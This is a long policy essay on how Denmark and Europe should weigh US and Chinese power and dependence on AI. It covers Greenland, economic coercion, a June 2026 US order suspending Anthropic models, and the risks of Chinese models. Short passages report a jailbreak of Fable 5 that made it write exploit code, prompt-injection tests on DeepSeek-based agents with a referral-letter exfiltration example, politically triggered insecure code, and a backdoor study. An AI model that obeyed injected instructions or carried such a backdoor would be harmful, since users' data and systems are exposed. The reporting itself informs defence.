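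Walt's theory explains what governments do, so a minister deciding what to do has to adapt it. It uses perceived intentions as a criterion, but governments misjudge each other, and Denmark needs to know how a power will really behave. The criterion is also hard to test, because whenever a country allies against a state, a scholar can conclude afterwards that the country must have felt threatened. Walt admitted that threats are hard to measure and replied that power is too. It helps to judge intentions by specific acts with known dates, and to separate what a government threatened from what it did.

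*Balancing on Land and at Sea*, an article in the journal International Security, disputes the common view that great powers almost always unite against the leading one. Sea powers with small armies frighten other countries less than land powers do, because they are less able to invade and occupy territory. This helps explain why no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. This argument is less reassuring about Greenland, because a sea power can take a huge island with only about 57,000 inhabitants.

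Walt thinks the United States is now provoking a reaction from other countries that it used to escape. In January, he wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Walt, 2026) that nobody should be surprised by how the world was responding to Trump's threats. He calls the American strategy "predatory hegemony" and says it aims to "extract concessions, tribute, and displays of deference from both allies and adversaries" (quoted in Foreign Affairs, 2026). A column in the Taipei Times (2026) expected other countries to respond with temporary coalitions, new trade pacts and perhaps even new military alliances.

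### Power, distance and weapons

The United States and China are closer to each other in total power than either is to anyone else. The American economy is more than 50 percent larger than China's at market exchange rates, and the United States has far more AI compute. China has four times as many people and makes nearly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods.

The United States has much more offensive capability than China. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States spent $997 billion on its military in 2024 and China spent $314 billion. The United States has 11 aircraft carriers to China's three. It also has bases on most continents, while China has one full naval base abroad, in Djibouti. China designed its forces mainly to fight near its own coast, so nearby countries are still exposed to them.

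The main difference between the American and Chinese records is distance. China has 14 neighbors by land, and Taiwan is about 130 kilometers away at the narrowest point. The United States has two land neighbors, but it keeps troops in dozens of allied countries that invited them. Distance matters less for spying and hacking. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the American National Security Agency had used its partnership with Danish military intelligence to spy on Angela Merkel and other European politicians through cables that cross Denmark. In May 2025 the Czech government blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for a campaign against its foreign ministry that began in 2022.

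A large lead in AI would raise the leader's total power and offensive capability, and make distance matter less. A Chinese system that could break into Danish power stations would be as dangerous run from Beijing as from Hamburg. A democracy would therefore have to compare the powers mainly by their intentions, which are the hardest of these four factors to judge.

### Greenland

Denmark helped found NATO, joined the war in Afghanistan after the 11 September 2001 attacks on the United States, and lost 44 soldiers there. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office, Trump declined to rule out using military or economic force to get Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom.

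The danger looked greatest a year later, after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Denmark then sped up its preparations, according to The Journal's *Denmark planned to blow up runways in Greenland if Trump followed through* (2026), which relays an investigation by DR. Danish soldiers flew to Greenland with explosives for the runways and stocks of blood. Fox News (2026), citing the same investigation, reported that the order was dated 13 January. Denmark, a NATO member, had made plans to fight American troops, which shows how seriously it took the American threat.

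On 17 January Trump announced a tariff on goods from Denmark and seven other European countries, all NATO allies that had sent military personnel to Greenland. The tariff was to start at 10 percent in February, rise to 25 percent in June and last until the parties agreed on the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump Hits 8 NATO Allies With Tariffs as He Pursues Greenland* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Tariff and Trade Framework Agreements with Europe* (2026), the European Parliament's trade committee responded by suspending work on a trade deal with the United States, and the European Union (EU) could have revived retaliatory tariffs on more than €90 billion of goods. On 21 January Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force, then withdrew the tariff threat after meeting NATO's secretary-general.

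In September, Trump and the leaders of Denmark and Greenland signed a defense agreement. According to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026), the United States may expand its base at Pituffik, set up "defense areas" at two named sites and add others later. Only NATO members may build military installations on the island, and the agreement would remain in force if Greenland became independent. Greenland stays under Danish control. The Danish parliament approved the deal in November by 109 votes to none, after Greenland's parliament had approved it without opposition. Trump, however, claimed that the deal gives the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs", according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026).

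Denmark kept its territory, and much of what it granted built on rights the United States already had under a 1951 treaty. That counts in America's favor, since a government that wanted conquest would not have settled for so little. But Trump got more bases after threatening an ally, and a future president could reasonably conclude that threatening Denmark again would get results. Trump also repeated at a NATO summit in July 2026 that American control of Greenland would be better.

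### Tariffs, elections and the use of force

Trump did carry out other tariff threats. In 2025 the United States imposed additional tariffs on EU goods, including 50 percent on steel and aluminum. A deal that summer capped the tariffs on most products at 15 percent. The Congressional Research Service notes that in December 2025 Washington reportedly suspended an agreement with Britain on technologies including AI, because of disputes over British digital and food rules. The tariffs cost European exporters money, but they are a much milder harm than the threat to take territory.

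American officials have also tried to influence who governs in Europe. In January 2025 Elon Musk, then a senior adviser to Trump, spoke by video to a rally of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. Vice President JD Vance met the party's co-leader in Munich on 14 February, nine days before a German election in which the AfD came second with 20.8 percent. In May the American homeland security secretary endorsed the nationalist candidate for president of Poland at a conference there, and he narrowly won. In August Denmark summoned the senior American diplomat in Copenhagen over reports that people close to Trump were running influence operations in Greenland. The American national security strategy of December 2025 made the policy official by calling for "cultivating resistance" within European countries to the direction Europe was taking.

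Endorsing a foreign party is legal and fairly common, and there is no good evidence that the endorsements decided either election. But a democracy choosing between the powers has reason to worry about what the same officials could do with a large lead in AI, which could write and target political messages far more cheaply than people can.

The United States also uses force much more often than China does. In June 2025 it bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. Since September 2025 it has sunk boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs, killing more than 100 people. It seized Maduro without authorization from Congress. By the spring of 2026 it was at war with Iran, and in November *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) described the two countries as stuck in a frozen war of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. Sisson, writing for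 the Brookings Institution, thinks the Trump administration is doing all this to show that nothing will restrain the United States in using its economic and military power.

None of these attacks was on a democracy, which gives democracies such as Denmark some reassurance. But Trump had already threatened Denmark, a democratic ally, over Greenland.

### China's support for Russia and pressure on its neighbors

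China has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its most harmful act toward Europe has been helping Russia fight its war in Ukraine. Three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared a friendship with "no limits". China has since bought Russian oil and sold Russia much of what its arms factories need. American officials said in April 2024 that about 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China, and that July NATO's leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of the war. China denies supplying weapons and says its trade with Russia is normal.

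The United States has harmed Ukraine too. In March 2025 it suspended arms deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week to put pressure on Kyiv. But it had armed Ukraine for three years before that, and withholding help from a country under attack for a week is different from supplying its attacker for years.

China claims Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people, and says it will use force if it has to. On 29 and 30 December 2025, its forces surrounded the island in an exercise and fired live rockets into nearby waters. This threat is much more serious than the American threat against Greenland. It concerns about 400 times as many people, and China has maintained it since 1949 and trains to carry it out. Beijing replies that Taiwan is a domestic matter, and most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state. But the Taiwanese have governed themselves for more than 75 years, and few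 want to live under the Communist Party.

China also claims most of the South China Sea, and it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against that claim in 2016. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard personnel carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near a disputed reef, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs on their disputed border, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died.

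Countries with no border dispute have faced economic pressure instead. Chatham House's *Trump’s Greenland tariffs show the UK must prepare for a new era* (2026) accuses both the United States and China of increasingly blatant economic coercion, but China has been coercing small and medium-sized democracies for longer.

| Target | What it had done | What China did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
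| Norway, 2010 | A Norwegian committee gave the Nobel Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo | Froze political contacts and hindered salmon imports | In 2016 Norway promised not to undermine China's "core interests" |
| South Korea, 2016–17 | Agreed to host an American missile defense system | Stopped group tours and shut most of one Korean retailer's stores | Eased after Seoul said it would not add more of the systems |
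| Australia, 2020 | Called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 | Put heavy tariffs on barley and wine and blocked other goods | China lifted most measures in 2023 and 2024 |
| Lithuania, 2021 | Let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" | Blocked nearly all Lithuanian exports | The EU complained to the World Trade Organization, then let the case lapse |
| Japan, 2025 | The prime minister said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival | Discouraged tourism, stopped seafood imports and later restricted exports with military uses | The prime minister refused to withdraw the remark |

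China fairly predictably punishes what other countries say or do about Taiwan, dissidents and Chinese security. A country that keeps quiet on these subjects can usually trade in peace, which some people find reassuring. But Norway had to stop saying certain things in return for normal relations, which shows what other countries could expect if China were much stronger. With a large lead in AI, the Chinese government could watch for such offenses in many more countries and punish more of them.

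China's political interference in Europe has been quieter than America's. An American vice president has courted the leader of Germany's AfD party. China had an agent working for one of the party's members of the European Parliament, and in September 2025 a German court sentenced him to four years and nine months in prison for spying.

### Which is the greater threat to Europe?

In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?* (Barkin and Bradford 2026), a debate on whether Europe was in danger of becoming an American or a Chinese colony. The two contributors differed in emphasis. Noah Barkin, who advises the Rhodium Group, argued that China is now a far greater threat than the United States to Europe's prosperity, security and way of life. He granted that Xi doesn't post tariff threats on social media or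 talk about seizing European territory. He sees this as part of the problem, because open American hostility unites Europeans, while they put off dealing with China. Chinese companies undercut their German rivals by 30 to 50 percent, Germany is losing 10,000 manufacturing jobs a month, and Beijing has issued decrees threatening countries that try to rely on it less.

*Why the EU should choose China over the US* (Zabala and Gallo, 2025), an opinion article published by Al Jazeera in June 2025, argued that Europe should side with China. Da Wei, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a similar case in *Europe Still Needs China* (Da, 2026), published in the American magazine Foreign Affairs in April 2026. He argued that Europe's quarrels with China are about material interests, while its quarrel with Washington is about Europe's identity. Vice President JD Vance told Europeans in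 Munich in 2025 that the two sides no longer shared fundamental values. A year later Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke there more warmly, calling America "a child of Europe", and received a standing ovation. Da considers the friendlier speech more dangerous. He argues that if Europeans replaced liberalism with a nationalism based on ancestry and faith, as Rubio invited them to, the EU would lose its reason to exist.

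Both men's employers give them some reason to lean the way they do, and each man's argument has a weakness the other could exploit. Much of what Barkin describes is competition rather than coercion. Cheap Chinese cars can ruin a German supplier, but American companies have also taken customers from European firms for decades. The coercion in his case is China's control of essential supplies. He never mentions Russia's war, which is the best evidence for his conclusion.

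Da acknowledges that Europeans regard Russia's invasion of Ukraine as existential and that China has supported Russia since it began. This undermines his argument, because Europe's dispute with China can then hardly be just about material interests. An Estonian, whose country Moscow ruled until 1991, would not see it that way. Da is more persuasive about American interference. A foreign government that states in its published strategy that it wants different parties in power poses a political threat that differs in kind from tariffs.

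Barkin has the stronger argument about what each power has done to Europe so far. The United States did not carry out its worst threats, while Chinese goods reach Russian weapons factories every week. The American threat may also end sooner, because Trump must leave office in January 2029 and his party lost control of Congress in November 2026, whereas Xi faces no election and no term limit. But American hostility could outlast Trump, since Vance may well seek to succeed him.

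Europe may also face both at once. On 19 November 2026, the day the Danish parliament voted on Greenland, Trump met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen (Reuters, in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Their declaration did not mention Ukraine, and it upheld the immunity of state officials in international courts, although the International Criminal Court has a warrant out for Putin. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London summed it up: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." The declaration is not binding, so it is weak evidence of a real partnership, but it still makes it harder to argue to Danes that an American lead would protect them from Beijing and Moscow.

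In the Carnegie debate, the legal scholar Bradford argued instead that European leaders had tried giving in to Washington and had only taught the Trump administration that bullying works. Gerbaudo (2025) had already urged the EU to deal with both powers as a bloc and play them off against each other. Bequelin (2025), in *Impasse*, doubted that even a break with Washington would bring Europe closer to Beijing. All three positions are compatible with Barkin's ranking of the threats, because a government can consider one power worse without trusting the other.

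### Why Denmark and Japan can disagree

There may be no single ranking of the three powers that holds for every democracy. Total power is the same whichever country is assessing it, but the other three criteria depend on where that country is and what each power wants from it.

| | Denmark | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | American forces are already in Greenland; China is some 7,000 km from Copenhagen | Chinese coast guard ships were near the disputed Senkaku Islands on 355 days in 2024 |
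| Offensive capability | The United States could take Greenland quickly; China could not land an army in Denmark | Chinese missiles can reach every Japanese city; about 55,000 American troops help to defend them |
| Intentions | Washington demanded Danish territory; Beijing supplies Russia, which threatens the Baltic | Beijing claims Japanese-held islands; Washington demanded tariffs and investment |

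A Japanese minister would readily choose the United States over China. In 2025 the United States put a 15 percent tariff on Japanese goods and obtained a promise of $550 billion in investment. That is expensive for Japan, but China claims islands that Japan governs. If American protection became less reliable, Japan would have even more reason to fear China.

Denmark's answer is less clear. The United States has guaranteed its defense since 1949, but is also the only country to threaten its territory in recent years. In December 2025, Denmark's military intelligence service listed the United States as a potential threat for the first time. Yet Denmark needs American help against Russia, and in June 2025, with the Greenland dispute unresolved, its parliament approved an agreement letting American troops use bases in Denmark itself. The foreign minister said that Denmark could cancel the agreement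 if the United States tried to annex Greenland. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, gives Danes another reason to doubt the American guarantee: no single country can realistically conquer Europe, so the United States has less need to stay there than in Asia, where China's military power keeps growing.

Even if Denmark decides that the United States is the more immediate threat, it needn't prefer a Chinese lead in AI. The United States could already take Greenland without better AI, but politics stopped it. A Chinese lead would add more to the danger Denmark faces than an American one, because distance now protects Denmark from China and AI would weaken that protection. But Europe could use trade to threaten Trump in January 2026, and a United States far ahead in AI might need European markets less. On balance, Denmark has more to fear from a large Chinese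 lead, but it also has good reason to fear a very large American one.

### What people in these countries think

In November 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) polled nearly 26,000 people in 21 countries. It asked whether they saw the United States as an ally that shares their country's interests and values, a necessary partner, a rival, or an adversary. Across the EU countries in the poll, the most common answer was necessary partner, while 16 percent chose ally and 20 percent chose rival or adversary. ECFR ran the poll two months before Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland.

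In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries outside the United States to name their country's most important ally and greatest threat, without giving them a list to choose from. In Canada, which Trump had talked of making the 51st state, 59 percent named the United States as the greatest threat and 55 percent named it as the most important ally. Japanese respondents most often named the United States as their ally and China as their threat.

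The Canadian result describes Canada's position well, even though it looks contradictory. ECFR's question would not have captured it, because each respondent had to pick one label. These answers are evidence of what voters believe, which a government needs to know to judge which policies it could get through parliament. They are poor evidence of which power is more dangerous, because most respondents have never had reason to study Chinese exports to Russian arms factories, while Trump is in the news every day.

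### What Britain owed Stalin

A democracy that decides which power is the lesser threat still has to decide how much to help that power. On 22 June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and that evening Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, promised on the radio to help the Soviets. Churchill knew that Joseph Stalin had caused a famine that killed millions, divided Poland with Hitler, annexed the Baltic states and attacked Finland. But the Soviet Union was far away, while the German air force was across the Channel and had spent the winter bombing London.

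The alliance that followed fits Walt's theory better than it fits the older one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defense by about 4.5 to one, so they were not uniting against the strongest side. Walt argues that they united because Germany's aggression made it more dangerous than its resources suggested.

Britain's obligations to the Soviet Union were limited. In July 1941 the two countries agreed to help each other and not to make a separate peace. British ships carried tanks and aircraft to Soviet ports through the Arctic. But Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt did not share their most important technology with Stalin. In August 1943 they agreed that neither country would tell anyone else about the atomic bomb without the other's consent, and Stalin learned about it from spies. Soon after Germany surrendered, Churchill had his planners study a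 war against the Soviet Union. In April 1949 Britain and Denmark joined an alliance against it.

Finland, also a democracy, made the opposite choice. It had lost territory to the Soviet Union in 1940, and it fought alongside Germany from 1941. Britain declared war on Finland that December. The Finns sided with Germany because their enemy was the neighboring Soviet Union. They did not admire Hitler's system of government any more than the British admired Stalin's.

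The British record also shows how easily limited help to another power can lead to hiding evidence of its crimes. In April 1943 the Germans announced that they had found the graves of thousands of Polish officers at Katyn. Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, examined the evidence and concluded that the Soviets had almost certainly killed them. The British government kept his report secret and avoided blaming its ally. Victory then left Stalin in control of half of Europe, including Poland, which Britain had gone to war to defend.

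Britain was fighting for its survival in the Second World War and could not have stayed out. Denmark today is not at war with the United States or China, so it is free to help neither. If it does help Washington, it can hold back whatever it would need to resist Washington later, and it can keep criticizing Washington publicly. As Stalin's ally, Churchill withheld the atomic bomb project from him but did not publicly condemn the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn.

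## Work out what dependence on each would cost

Denmark can still depend on both powers even if it refuses to help either. Dependence harms a country most visibly when the supplier's government cuts off the supply. It can also do harm without a cut-off, because a government that fears one may give way on another issue to avoid it.

### How control of a hub becomes power over its users

Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative headquartered near Brussels. In 1977, its first year, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks had only wanted something faster and safer than telegrams, but each new bank joined the network that others already used, so the largest network kept growing.

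In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that many global networks grow around a few hubs that everyone else has to go through. A state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could see every prisoner. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. The state can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, with US and EU agreement, and again in 2018, over the EU's objections.

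Besides authority over the hub, the state needs laws and agencies that let it use that authority. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could spy on internet traffic but lacked the domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from it. They added that such institutions can change when a government perceives a new threat.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it brings, so a successful threat counts as much as an actual cut-off. But much trade gives nobody this power, because buyers can go elsewhere when many sellers offer the same thing, as with wheat. For each layer of AI, a minister therefore has to ask who could withhold it, how soon users would suffer, and what they could use instead.

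| Layer | Who could withhold it | When a user would notice | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China | After months, when makers of new equipment run short | Refineries elsewhere, which take years to build |
| Chips | The United States, and to some extent Taiwan and the Netherlands | When the user needs more chips or the old ones fail | Huawei chips, which are weaker and scarce |
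| Cloud | The United States | The same day | European providers, after a move lasting months or years |
| Leading closed models | The United States | The same day | A rival model, within days if the user has prepared |
| New versions of open-weight models | Mostly China | At the next release | The old version, or another maker's model |

### Minerals and chips

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing began to require a license for each export of seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The rule applied to buyers in every country, even though Europe had no part in Trump's tariffs. By early June several European makers of car parts had shut production lines.

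In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a method the United States has long used with chips, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. Beijing suspended the October rules after trade talks with Washington, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licenses are still in force. China has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, a ban on selling the United States gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). European factories therefore depend on relations between Washington and Beijing.

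A shortage of magnets would slow the building of data centers and robots, but existing data centers would keep running. Similarly, Washington can stop Nvidia from selling chips to Denmark, and since December 2024 it has claimed control even over chips that foreign factories make with American equipment, as Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* explains. But it cannot easily stop Denmark from using the chips it already has.

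The Biden administration's last chip rule, from January 2025, shows how Washington might ration new chips among its friends. It sorted the world into three groups and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. That set included Denmark but not Poland or Estonia, though both are NATO members. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, so a country can also lose its favored status when Washington withdraws the rule that granted it.

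### Cloud services and sanctions

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 percent of the European cloud market. A cloud company can read or lock whatever it stores, so this layer gives Washington both powers that Farrell and Newman describe. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, under oath, whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never get French citizens' data without French consent. He said he could not, but that American authorities had never obtained data this way.

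The clearest European case of a cut-off involves individuals. On 20 August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, because of the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* (Corlin, 2026) describes how American companies then shut him out. Guillou and a Canadian colleague, Kimberly Prost, could no longer get goods, services or payments from Amazon, Airbnb, PayPal, Visa or Mastercard, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025). Some European firms joined in, though no law required them to. A European bank may close a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its business in America.

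Guillou did his job in the Netherlands under a treaty that the Netherlands and France had signed, and neither government could get his cards to work. A Danish official deciding whether to fine an American technology company might reasonably think about that. Washington has used these sanctions on a small number of people so far and has never cut off a European ministry or hospital this way, but it could add a name to the list without any new law or technology.

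### June 2026: the order to cut off foreigners

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations that defend software could use it.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from letting foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own staff, use two of its models without a license. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic told customers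 that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that its older models remained online.

The reasons came out over the following days. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

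Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was judging its own product, but outsiders can repeat that test. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but refuses more harmless requests. The safeguards therefore had a flaw, apparently a small one, that the company could fix within weeks.

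The legal basis was weak. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department had told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power that Lutnick now claimed. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export control bureau told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to. In 2019 the United States had lacked a domestic institution for imposing such controls, but a single letter turned out to be enough.

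### Who lost access, and who got it back first

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU obtained an offer of Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Security specialists in other allied countries also lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* adds that British hospitals had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. It is hard to believe that hospitals had already done this with a model that was three days old. The practical damage was probably small because so few people had had time to depend on it.

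On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations, all American, use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reported that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and tell the government about malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

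Foreign users of Mythos waited longer. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave the newer model to American testing bodies before launch, but not to their British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says British officials fear that American companies are turning protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the institute out, and OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so this may have been a single decision by one company.

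### What the case shows about intent

The order treated Danes and Russians alike, but nothing in the officials' explanations suggests that they considered Britain or Denmark a danger. They may have been targeting Anthropic more than any country. The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of the company's models, and Anthropic had refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *Who pulls the plug?*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that a federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish the company. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the June order continued this feud, which would mean that allies lost access because of a domestic American dispute.

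Washington also asked its allies for nothing in return for access, whereas a government that wanted to use the models as leverage would have demanded something. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials indicated they would rather lift the ban worldwide than make exceptions for individual countries.

The way the ban ended is less reassuring. The administration had two weeks to think about allies, yet on 26 June it restored access only for American organizations. The evidence fits indifference better than hostility, but indifference is in one way harder for Denmark to deal with. A country can usually avoid China's economic punishments by keeping quiet, whereas nothing Denmark could have said or done would have kept Fable 5 running on 13 June.

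The case also made a future threat more credible. Before June 2026, a president who told Denmark to give up Greenland or lose its AI would have had to persuade the Danes that American law allowed the cutoff and that an American company would comply. Now they have seen Anthropic comply within hours, even though this meant shutting out its own American customers.

### Why nobody can switch off an open-weight model

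A hospital that downloads an open-weight model keeps it as a file, often hundreds of gigabytes, on its own disks and can run it on its own chips without an internet connection. Neither the maker nor the maker's government can delete the file or find out what the doctors ask. A Chinese model would work just as well if every Chinese AI company closed.

The maker can still withhold the next version. Alibaba, which had published most of its models, kept its largest one closed in 2025. A hospital that stopped getting new versions would fall behind gradually. Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a year after the last release the hospital's model would be around 16 months behind, unless it found another supplier. A model that far behind could still write letters to patients, but it probably wouldn't be good enough for the people defending the hospital's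 network against newer AI.

American policy has sometimes made Chinese models more attractive. The January 2025 chip rule also restricted exports of the parameters of advanced closed models, but exempted those that had been published. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries outside the favored group a reason to move to open models, with China as the main provider. The June 2026 ban had the same effect, since Kimi K2.7 stayed available throughout.

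### Risks inside Chinese models

The hospital loses this protection if it uses a Chinese company's own app, because its staff would then send patients' data to servers in China. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the DeepSeek app in January 2025, and the Czech government banned it from public administration that July. Running a downloaded model avoids this problem, but the model still contains whatever its maker trained into it.

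Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and some of the resulting censorship remains in the models' published parameters. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Users can remove some of this censorship by retraining a model, as the American company Perplexity did when it published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answers questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Censorship matters a great deal for teaching schoolchildren history but very little for summarizing blood tests.

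Security is a bigger worry for a hospital. CAISI also tested AI agents, programs that use a model to act on their own, for example by reading and answering email. When it planted malicious instructions in the material the agents read, those running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as those running on American models. Someone could hide such an instruction in a referral letter and get the hospital's agent to send patient records to a stranger.

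In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time when the request had no political content, but 27 percent of the time when the same kind of request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. The Commerce Department promotes American AI and CrowdStrike sells protection against such threats, so both had an interest in the results, but anyone can download the models and check. The tests covered models from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

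Nobody has publicly shown that a major Chinese model contains a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, but it would be hard to rule one out. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws if it gave 2024, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behavior. An American closed model could contain a backdoor too, and a Danish hospital would have even less chance of finding it because it cannot inspect the model's parameters.

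### China's case for becoming indispensable

In an April 2020 speech, later published in the party journal Qiushi, Xi Jinping told a party commission to make international production chains more dependent on China, so that China could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies and retaliate if they did. He presented this as self-defense, during the pandemic and after American sanctions on Huawei.

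For AI, the argument applies best to middle powers such as Canada or Indonesia. If their factories and hospitals run on Chinese technology, their governments will be more reluctant to join American restrictions on China. Chinese leaders describe their offer of this technology more generously. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organization.

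A middle power can take the offer seriously, since cheap models that it can keep are worth having. Open-weight models are also a poor tool for the deterrence Xi described, because China cannot take them back. China would gain much more leverage if middle powers also bought Huawei chips, Chinese cloud services and Chinese robots, which all need spare parts or support. A country that wants the benefit without the pressure should download the models and be much more careful about buying Chinese hardware and services.

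### Huawei and 5G: an earlier choice of supplier

European governments faced a similar choice over 5G mobile networks. The Chinese company Huawei sold good equipment at low prices. The United States warned that Beijing could use it to spy on European networks or shut them down, though no European government has published proof that Huawei did either. In 2019 the leading Danish operator, TDC, chose the Swedish company Ericsson. That December a Danish newspaper reported on a recording of officials from the Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. The officials discussed a threat from China's ambassador, who had apparently told the islands' leaders that they would lose a trade deal if Huawei did not get their 5G contract. The embassy denied it.

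In 2020 an American rule about chips led Britain to reverse its decision to use a Chinese supplier. In January the government let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks. In May the United States barred Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for whatever Huawei used instead. In July the government banned new purchases and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment. It estimated that its decisions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Much of that came from reversing the decision after operators had already bought equipment.

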